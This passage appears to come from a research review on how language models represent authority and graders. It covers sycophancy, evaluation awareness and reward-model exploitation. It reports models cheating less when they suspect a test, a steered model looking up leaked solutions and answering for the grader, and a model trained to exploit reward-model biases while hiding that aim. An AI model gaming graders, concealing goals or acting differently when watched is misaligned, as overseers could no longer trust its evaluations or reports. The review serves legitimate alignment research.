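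The credentials and their match to the subject may explain why the effect of rank was so much larger in the medical experiment, but neither study varied the two separately. To settle this, researchers could give Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies used, one set of medical questions and vary the speaker, the position, the wording of the rank and its relevance to the question. This gives 16 combinations, and in each one they would measure how much agreement rose from the lowest rank to the highest.

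Researchers should also train a probe to read the speaker's rank and test it on titles it had not seen. If the probe could read a user's claimed rank but that rank didn't affect whether the model agreed with the user, the model would be encoding the claim and discounting it. If the probe could read the rank of third parties but not of users, that would support Wang and colleagues' account of why users' claims have no effect.

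### Whether the correct answer was erased

Joswin and colleagues also tested whether the model still encodes the correct answer when it follows a wrong hint. They trained linear and non-linear probes to read the correct letter from activations on questions without hints, then applied the probes to the same questions with a physician's hint. The probes were still almost perfectly accurate when Gemma did not follow the hint, but when it did, their accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after the peak layer, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that the hint had erased the correct answer.

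The probes can't show this because they were trained only on questions the model gets right without a hint, where the correct answer is always the one the model is about to give. A probe trained on those questions may learn to predict the model's upcoming choice instead of the correct answer. It would then succeed whenever the model ignored the hint and fail whenever the model followed it, even if the activation still encoded the correct answer.

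The following example, which is not from the paper, shows how. Suppose a model has two options, A and B, and each activation has two numbers. The first is 3 if the model is about to choose A and −3 if it is about to choose B. The second is 1 if the model's own knowledge favours A and −1 if it favours B. Without hints, the activations are (3, 1) for A and (−3, −1) for B, so the difference-in-means vector is (6, 2).

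If a physician's hint makes the model choose B although its knowledge favours A, the activation is (−3, 1). Its score is 6×(−3) + 2×1 = −16, so the probe predicts B, even though the second number still records the correct answer perfectly. A non-linear probe would have the same problem, because nothing in its training data shows which number to use when the two indicate different answers.

Researchers would need to train a probe on activations from prompts with hints and test it on new questions where the model gave in to the hint. The hinted letter is always wrong on these questions, so a probe could learn to rule it out and be right a third of the time by guessing. Accuracy well above a third would show that the last token's activations still encode the correct answer. Otherwise, the answer might still be encoded at earlier tokens, which these probes do not read.

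Some of Joswin and colleagues' own examples fit badly with complete erasure. When they asked Gemma to reason step by step about a diabetic patient who had gone without insulin, it correctly worked out that the patient's bicarbonate would be low, but then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate was high. In another case, Qwen changed the medical facts to fit the hint, attributing a caramel-like odour to the wrong disease.

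Two other studies suggest that a model can retain the correct answer even when it gives a wrong one, though neither tested physicians' hints. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined reasoning models under sustained pressure to accept a wrong answer. In one class of failures, the correct letter was still the most probable next token in 84% of cases when the model had finished reasoning and was about to answer. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) proposes that models suppress what they know when they agree with a user's error, and that this conflict leaves a detectable trace. In four reasoning models, sycophantic reasoning was easier to detect from activations than correct reasoning.

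### Why an average authority vector could fail

Joswin and colleagues next tested whether they could transfer the effect of the hint as a vector. For each question q, they took the activation at the last token of the peak layer and computed

v_q = h_physician − h_no hint.

Adding v_q to the activation from the same question without a hint made the model switch to the hinted letter in 63–82% of cases, depending on the model. Adding the average of these vectors over all questions did so in at most 7% of cases, no more than a random vector. They also computed the difference in activations between the physician's hint and the first-year student's. Adding each question's own difference in the student condition lowered accuracy towards the level in the physician condition, while adding the average difference had almost no effect. They concluded that models have no general "trust this more" direction,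 and that simple vectors could not prevent authority bias.

The successful transfers show that a single activation carries most of what makes the model switch, but they don't isolate authority. By definition, h_no hint + v_q = h_physician, so adding v_q replaced the no-hint activation with the physician activation, as in activation patching. The replacement contained everything that differed between the two prompts, including the letter the model was about to choose.

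The average vector could fail for two reasons even if the model has a general representation of authority. The hinted letter differs between questions, so the effects on the letters can cancel out in the average. Authority could also multiply the weight of the hint, and adding a fixed vector to the answer cannot reproduce that effect.

The example below, again not from the paper, illustrates both. Suppose the activation at the peak layer has one number for each option from A to D, and the model chooses the option with the highest number. The model's own knowledge adds 3 to the correct option. A student's hint adds 1 to the hinted option, and a physician's hint adds 5.

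| Correct | Hinted | Student's hint | Physician's hint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | (3, 1, 0, 0), chooses A | (3, 5, 0, 0), chooses B | (0, 4, 0, 0) |
| B | C | (0, 3, 1, 0), chooses B | (0, 3, 5, 0), chooses C | (0, 0, 4, 0) |
| C | D | (0, 0, 3, 1), chooses C | (0, 0, 3, 5), chooses D | (0, 0, 0, 4) |
| D | A | (1, 0, 0, 3), chooses D | (5, 0, 0, 3), chooses A | (4, 0, 0, 0) |

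Adding each question's own difference to the activation with the student's hint changes the answer, but adding the average difference, (1, 1, 1, 1), does not, because it raises all four options equally.

Yet this model does have a general measure of authority. Its activation is

knowledge + a × hint,

where the hint is (0, 1, 0, 0) for B, and a is 1 for a student and 5 for a physician on every question. If an earlier layer stores a along some direction, adding 4 along that direction would change all four answers. The same intervention would do nothing without a hint, because a would then multiply zero. Joswin and colleagues added the average hint vector to prompts that had no hint, so nothing in those prompts told the model which wrong letter to choose.

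Their average vectors did differ with rank. In Gemma, the physician's average hint vector had a length of 61.2 at the peak layer, compared with 40.6–44.7 for the others. Its cosine with the first-year student's vector was only 0.57. In Qwen, the difference was smaller, with a cosine of 0.85. Averaging therefore preserved some difference between ranks, although this could come from the words in the titles. A better test would add the average difference between physician and student at the tokens that name the source, in layers before the model has combined rank with the hinted letter.

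### Rank across fields

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, had already measured the effect of rank in mathematics, law and medicine, using 11 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each field had four ranks. In mathematics, they were high-school student, undergraduate, graduate student and professor. The hints, which could be right or wrong, came after the question.

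The table shows how hints changed the accuracy of a DeepSeek‑R1 model on medical licensing questions, where it scored 54.3% without a hint.

| Source | Correct hint (points) | Wrong hint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Correct hints from a first-year student made the model less accurate. They also lowered accuracy by 8.3 points in Gemma 2 9B and 9.2 points in Gemma 3 12B. A source's rank can therefore affect whether a hint raises or lowers accuracy, as well as by how much.

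The pattern extended to other fields. In mathematics, a wrong hint from a high-school student raised the accuracy of OLMo 3.1 32B by 1.6 points, while one from a professor lowered it by 16.5. In law, wrong hints lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 14.7 points when they came from an undergraduate and by 39.7 when they came from a senior legal counsel, although the drops for the two middle ranks were out of order.

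Some of the other results look like artefacts of the prompt format. A wrong hint attributed to a first-year student raised Qwen‑2.5‑14B's accuracy on the medical licensing questions by 18.1 points, more than a correct hint attributed to the student did. Llama 3.1 8B scored 31% without a hint, compared with the baseline of roughly 60% in Joswin and colleagues' study. Adding a hint may have made some models more likely to answer with a letter at all.

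Other behavioural studies also found that models give more weight to some sources than others. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 11 of 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals when sources conflicted. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), identical answers influenced models more when attributed to human experts than to friends or other language models.

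### Average vectors that did change deference

Mammen and colleagues also built a difference-in-means vector that seemed to work. They wrote correct answers to about 90 questions in the style of an expert and of a novice, without naming either, and subtracted the average novice activation from the average expert activation. When a physician gave a wrong hint, subtracting this vector in the middle layers brought accuracy back towards the baseline. However, two of the researchers later reported the failure described above.

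The results may differ because the model computes authority as a multiplier before it combines the hint with the answer. The successful vector acted in the middle layers, while the unsuccessful one acted at the last token of a layer where the hinted letter was already ahead. But Mammen and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors, and their vector also contrasts formal with casual writing, so it may not represent authority.

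Kumar and Chopra provide stronger evidence that average vectors can change deference. They used trivia questions with two options and added a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]." When X was wrong, the note changed 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost unaffected. In all five open models, hedged notes were the least persuasive and notes citing a verified source were the most persuasive.

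They then computed one difference-in-means direction for wrong notes from a source and another for wrong claims from a user who said they were a domain expert. The table shows how removing each direction changed compliance.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong source (points) | Wrong user (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5‑27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT‑OSS‑20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
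| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo‑3.1‑32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen and GPT‑OSS, the user direction mainly affected compliance with users, and the source direction compliance with sources. The separation was only partial in OLMo, where removing the source direction reduced compliance with users as much as removing the user direction did.

The results are surprising because the two directions were almost the same, with a cosine of 0.995 in GPT‑OSS. Removing the user direction in that model also removes 99% of the source direction's squared length, yet it had only about an eighth of the effect on compliance with sources that removing the source direction had. Kumar and Chopra suggest that later layers are very sensitive to the small remaining difference, but they did not isolate it. They also built a separate vector from the contrast between source and user,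 and shifting activations along it closed 55–61% of the gap between compliance with sources and compliance with users.

These results don't yet show that models have a direction for authority itself. Kumar and Chopra's main "authority" vector contrasts prompts with and without a source's note, so it may represent the presence of an endorsement. Removing it lowered compliance with wrong sources on the trivia questions by 16 to 38 points in four open models. In the fifth, Gemma‑4‑26B, scores along the vector rose with the strength of the source's wording, but removing it lowered compliance only from 58.7% to 55.8%. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the source's strength, but its compliance didn't seem to depend on this direction.

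### Status between models

Models also respond to their own status relative to a partner's. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), two models rated the sentiment of the same film review, saw each other's ratings and decided whether to revise their own. Deference was the share of trials in which a model moved towards its partner's rating. The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show how either model represented status.

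| Pair | Status | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT‑4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| | First is senior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT‑4.1 nano and GPT‑3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| | First is senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| | Second is senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Calling one copy of a model a senior expert and the other a junior trainee created a 35-point gap between them, but Barkett concludes that capability matters more than status. Junior status raised the second copy's deference by 15.2 points, while replacing that copy with the weaker GPT‑3.5 Turbo, at equal status, raised the second model's deference by 33.8 points.

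This comparison doesn't isolate capability, because the stronger model also deferred much more in the mixed pair. This is probably because two different models disagree more often than two copies of the same model, and a model can defer only when its partner has given a different rating. The failure to reverse the hierarchy may also reflect GPT‑3.5 Turbo's particular behaviour more than capability, since its deference stayed between 74% and 78% whatever its status.

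### Deference as approval or as evidence

Models may defer to experts for reasons other than a wish to please. Shapira and colleagues tested the role of approval in their study of in-context updating. They told the GPT‑5.6 and Claude 5 models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and that only factual accuracy counted. The user's wrong belief had a similar effect in both cases. Separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer.

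The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy, as would be expected if they treat an endorsement as evidence. The behaviour could still have originated in approval, since preference training could have taught the models a habit of agreeing that persists when the user isn't watching.

To look for a shared mechanism, the researchers set 1,000 weights to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5‑7B, out of billions in each. They chose the weights using only examples in which the model had given in to a user. The altered models gave in to users less often, but they were also less willing to follow credible sources, even when the source was right. Their general abilities hardly changed. When the researchers chose the weights again using only examples with credible sources, about a third matched the original selection. When they used new examples of giving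 in to users, 70–85% matched.

Agreement with users and deference to sources therefore seem to rely on some of the same internal mechanisms in these two models, which is compatible with the partly separate directions that Kumar and Chopra found. An intervention against sycophancy could thus make a model worse at accepting corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed credible sources much less often when they were right.

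## Representations of the judge in training and testing

The physicians and users in the previous section offered the model an answer, whereas a grader judges the model's own answer. In training, the grader may be a person, a reward model or a program, and it often isn't the user. The grader's standard can differ from the user's. A user who asks for code wants it to work, while a program that runs five tests accepts any code that passes them. A model that represented the grader separately from the user could produce answers that the grader accepts but that serve the user poorly.

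### Knowing about a judge and wanting its approval

A model can detect that it is in a test without trying to please whoever runs the test. A simple formula, which none of the studies below use, keeps the two apart. Suppose a model chooses the answer with the highest value of

q + λpa,

where q is the answer's merit apart from any judge, p is the probability the model assigns to being judged, a is how much the judge would approve, and λ is the weight the model gives to that approval.

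Suppose the model has failed a task. It can admit this (q = 2, a = 0) or fake a result (q = 0, a = 3, because the grader checks only the final number). Faking has the higher value if 3λp > 2. If λ = 0, the model admits the failure even when it is certain it is being tested. If λ = 1, it fakes the result once p exceeds two-thirds. If the judge watches for cheating, a is negative for faking, so faking becomes less attractive as p rises.

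Awareness of a judge corresponds to p, and wanting its approval corresponds to λ. A direction for p could be easy to read but unrelated to approval-seeking. A model could also behave as if λ were high only because training rewarded certain kinds of answer, without teaching it anything about graders.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between descriptive representations and evaluative ones, which track how favourable something is to the model in its current context. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma‑3‑27B to predict which tasks the model would prefer. The probe scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but the order reversed when the model played an evil character. A comparable probe for a judge's approval would have to predict the model's choices, not just whether a judge is present.

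### Awareness of being tested

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for p in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a difference-in-means vector from 16 pairs of prompts in which the model was talking either to "a real user" or to "an AI evaluator", and used it to separate real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model but fell below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. Real chats also differ from benchmark questions in style and subject, so the vector may partly be picking up those differences.

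In the Olmo models, the vector separated the two sets before any fine-tuning, and separated them better after supervised fine-tuning. This kind of awareness therefore doesn't require preference training.

The vector hardly predicted when a model would mention being evaluated. A judge model rated such mentions from 0 to 3 and gave at least 93.9% of each model's outputs a zero. Across all models and layers, the correlation between the vector's score and the rating stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Steering towards the evaluator side still raised the average rating, by up to 0.7 points in Olmo3‑7B and 0.2 in Olmo3‑32B. A vector built from the word "evaluator" could have this effect just by making the model more likely to talk about evaluation.

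In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on its pre-release tests to report that commercial models are becoming harder to monitor in several ways. Anthropic looked for effects of test awareness inside its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts, and a judge model scored whether internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. The judge found such a connection in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how the awareness changed those choices.

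One small experiment did measure a change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7%. In Fable 5.1, the same line lowered it only from 57% to 53%. The formula predicts the fall in Fable 5.2 if the model gives weight to the approval of a judge who dislikes cheating. But the line also indicates that behaviour matters in this task, and a model could respond to that without giving weight to anyone's approval. peralice calls the results very tentative.

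### Steering between a human and an automated grader

The LessWrong post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* tested whether the kind of judge matters. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6‑27B. The prompts in each pair gave the same task, but one said that a script would check the answer against the correct one, and the other said that a person would read the answer and rate its quality. The researchers computed a vector from the average difference in activations at layer 36, at the last token before the model began its reply. They then added this vector at every token, with a positive sign to steer towards the automated grader and a negative sign to steer towards the human one.

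| Test | Towards the automated grader | Towards the human grader |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and corporate espionage scenarios | More harmful choices | Fewer harmful choices |
| Blackmail scenario | Slightly fewer harmful choices | No clear effect |
| Machiavelli, a set of text adventures | More killing and power-seeking, less deception | Less killing and power-seeking, more deception |
| TruthfulQA | Less accurate | More accurate at moderate strengths |
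| Chess against a very strong program | More thought about cheating, no clear rise in cheating | Much more fair play |
| Tasks with an exploitable grading rule | More exploitation | Better answers with lower scores |
| Personality questions | Less agreeable and open, more Machiavellian | The reverse |
| Competition mathematics | Slightly less accurate | Slightly less accurate |
| Refusal of harmful requests | No clear effect | No clear effect |
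| Coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating | No effect given | More cheating |
| Three sycophancy benchmarks | Less sycophantic or unchanged | More sycophantic |

The last three rows come from early attempts in which the researchers have less confidence. In another of these attempts, a bet about donations, steering towards the human grader reduced the model's bias. Steering weakly towards the automated grader increased the bias, while steering strongly towards it reduced the bias.

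On ordinary coding tasks, steering made no significant difference to the success rate. However, the researchers had accidentally left the solutions in each project's history. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* reports that the model tried to look them up in 6 of 100 attempts when steered towards the human side, 11 without steering, and 15 when steered towards the automated side.

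Some of these effects make sense if the vector changes what the model expects a judge to approve of (a in the formula). Human raters often reward warmth and agreement, so a model that expects a human rater might become more sycophantic. The model clearly answered for the grader in some TruthfulQA cases, where it worked out the correct answer, reasoned that trivia tests often treat common misconceptions as correct, and gave the misconception.

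Other effects of steering can't be explained as attempts to score well, because no plausible grading script would reward an answer for killing someone. The researchers conclude that steering shifts the model's persona more broadly, perhaps towards treating every task as a game to exploit. A commenter suggested that automated grading implies nothing real is at stake. In that case, the model might behave badly because it thinks the scenario is fictional, rather than because it cares about its score.

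### Approval, formality or the idea of a test

The two prompts in each pair differ in more than the grader. The script checks for a correct answer, while the person rates overall quality. Another commenter separated these differences by writing prompts for all four combinations: machine or human (M or H), and correctness or quality (C or Q). The directions were

evaluator = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

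criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2,

and their sum is MC − HQ, a recreation of the original vector. The original had a cosine of 0.66 with the evaluator direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction, so it mixes the two.

The commenter then removed each direction from the other and steered with what was left. In each pair of figures below, the first is for steering towards the human or quality side and the second is for steering towards the opposite side. The reward-hacking gap is presumably how much an answer's score under the stated rule exceeds its general quality.

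| Vector | Murder rate, strength 0.1 | Reward-hacking gap, strength 0.3 | TruthfulQA accuracy, strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% / 88% | 5 / 32 | 88.1% / 79.6% |
| Evaluator only | 72% / 72% | 8 / 30 | 87.6% / 83.2% |
| Criterion only | 56% / 78% | 11 / 16 | 86.3% / 82.5% |
| One random vector | 66% / 72% | 17 / 14 | 85.3% / 85.7% |

The evaluator part affected reward hacking, while the criterion part affected violence. The commenter also attributes the effect on truthfulness to the evaluator, but the two parts changed TruthfulQA scores by almost the same amount (4.4 and 3.8 points). The violence results are not robust, since at a strength of 0.3 the random vector alone lowered the rate of leaking secrets from 94% to 48%. The personality results replicated only in part. Steering towards the automated grader lowered agreeableness from 77 to 62 but left Machiavellianism at 34.

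Approval itself is unlikely to be a large part of the vector. Neither prompt indicates whether the judge will like the answer, so the contrast between them doesn't separate a pleased judge from a displeased one. The vector could still represent the kind of answer each judge tends to like.

The vector partly reflects formality. Its cosine with a contrast between mechanical and warm writing was 0.34, so that contrast accounts for about 12% of its squared length. The Jacobian lens gave words such as "thoughtful" and "warmly" on the human side, and code formatting on the other. With strong steering towards the human grader, the model sometimes chatted warmly about a mathematics problem instead of giving a definite answer. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth can raise sycophancy on its own, so the sycophancy results don't establish that the model was trying to please a human grader.

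The idea of a test plays a smaller part. The cosine with a contrast between a benchmark and real work was 0.27, and with the mere mention of grading it was zero. The zero is unsurprising because both prompts mention grading. In a follow-up, the researchers compared each note about a grader with no note at all. The two resulting shifts in activation, s for the script and h for the human, had similar lengths and a cosine of about 0.8. If their lengths are equal, then

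(s − h)·(s + h) = |s|² − |h|² = 0,

so the steering vector, s − h, is at right angles to what the two notes have in common. That common part might represent being judged, or only the presence of an extra note. Steering from the human note towards no note did not increase harmful choices in the agentic scenarios, so the harm seems to come from the automated grader and not from the absence of a human one.

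None of this distinguishes the grader from the user. The person who rates the answer could be the person who asked for it, and the evaluator takes the user's place in Heidari and colleagues' prompts.

### A model trained to exploit reward models

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) separated pleasing reward models from pleasing users by giving a model the first aim. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Few users want chocolate in every recipe, so exploiting such a bias is hard to mistake for an attempt to please the user.

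Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three of them identified it. Besides SAE features, they used the training data and the model's own text. When the researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. Both of those sampling methods failed on the new version, so they used an SAE. They summed each feature's activity at the token that marks the assistant's turn, then examined the 20 most active features. Feature 30277 was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. These behaviours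 share no vocabulary, so the feature is less likely to be responding to wording. The SAE in the original audit was trained partly on the invented documents, but this one had never processed them.

The feature was also active on the invented documents, which describe the biases without exploiting them. It could therefore represent what reward models score highly (a) without representing any wish to satisfy them (λ). In the original Llama, it responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues report no steering or ablation experiments with it, and they don't know whether finding it would have led an auditor to the hidden aim.

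Behaviour gives better evidence of an aim. Sheshadri and colleagues rewarded a model for exploiting reward models' biases, but left five biases out of this training. The model came to exploit those five as well, although it had learned only from documents that reward models score them highly. It may have learned to pursue high scores, or to do whatever the documents described.

Later work hasn't settled this. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small add-on that makes models report behaviours they have learned. With it, the rebuilt model reported 16 of the 52 biases, up from 2, but never reported that it was trying to score well with reward models. The add-on learned from examples with one behaviour per model, so it may not be able to report a general aim.

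In *When are concealment features learned*, Hoffend tested whether the rebuilt model gives reward models special treatment. The prompts attributed new preferences, such as a liking for bullet points, to reward models, peer reviewers or ordinary readers. The replies matched the preference in 80.0% of cases for both reward models and peer reviewers, and in 78.4% for ordinary readers.

The test was probably too crude to detect a difference. It had no condition without a stated preference, and the automatic checks were loose. Any reply containing "18" counted as mentioning a historical figure, so a bread recipe that called for baking at 180 °C would pass. With five preferences, a score of exactly 80% would also result if four checks always passed and the fifth always failed.

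Hoffend also compared SAE features between replies that hid the aim and replies that confessed it. A feature for appreciative, validating language was more active in the replies that hid it, but only after the model had been trained to conceal the aim. In one example from Sheshadri and colleagues, the model at that stage deflected a question about its habits by first praising the questions as thought-provoking. Flattering a user can thus help a model hide an aim that concerns a different judge.

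### When the user and the grader want the same thing

In ordinary training, the grader's approval and the user's approval are harder to tell apart because reward models often favour agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested current reward models for this bias, using only questions that each model judged correctly when the user offered no opinion. It lists the bias among those that are hard to remove with simple linear fixes, because the direction for the bias inside the reward model lines up with the reward signal. A language model that learned only to score well with such a grader would look eager to please its users.

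Shapira and colleagues addressed part of this problem by changing who would see the answer, in the comparison of visible and private graders described in the previous section. A further test, which none of these studies has run, would give the user and the grader opposite preferences, such as long answers for one and short answers for the other, and then swap them. A direction that represents the grader's approval should follow the grader's preference in both versions. If the model relies on that direction, ablating it should make answer length depend more on the user's preference.
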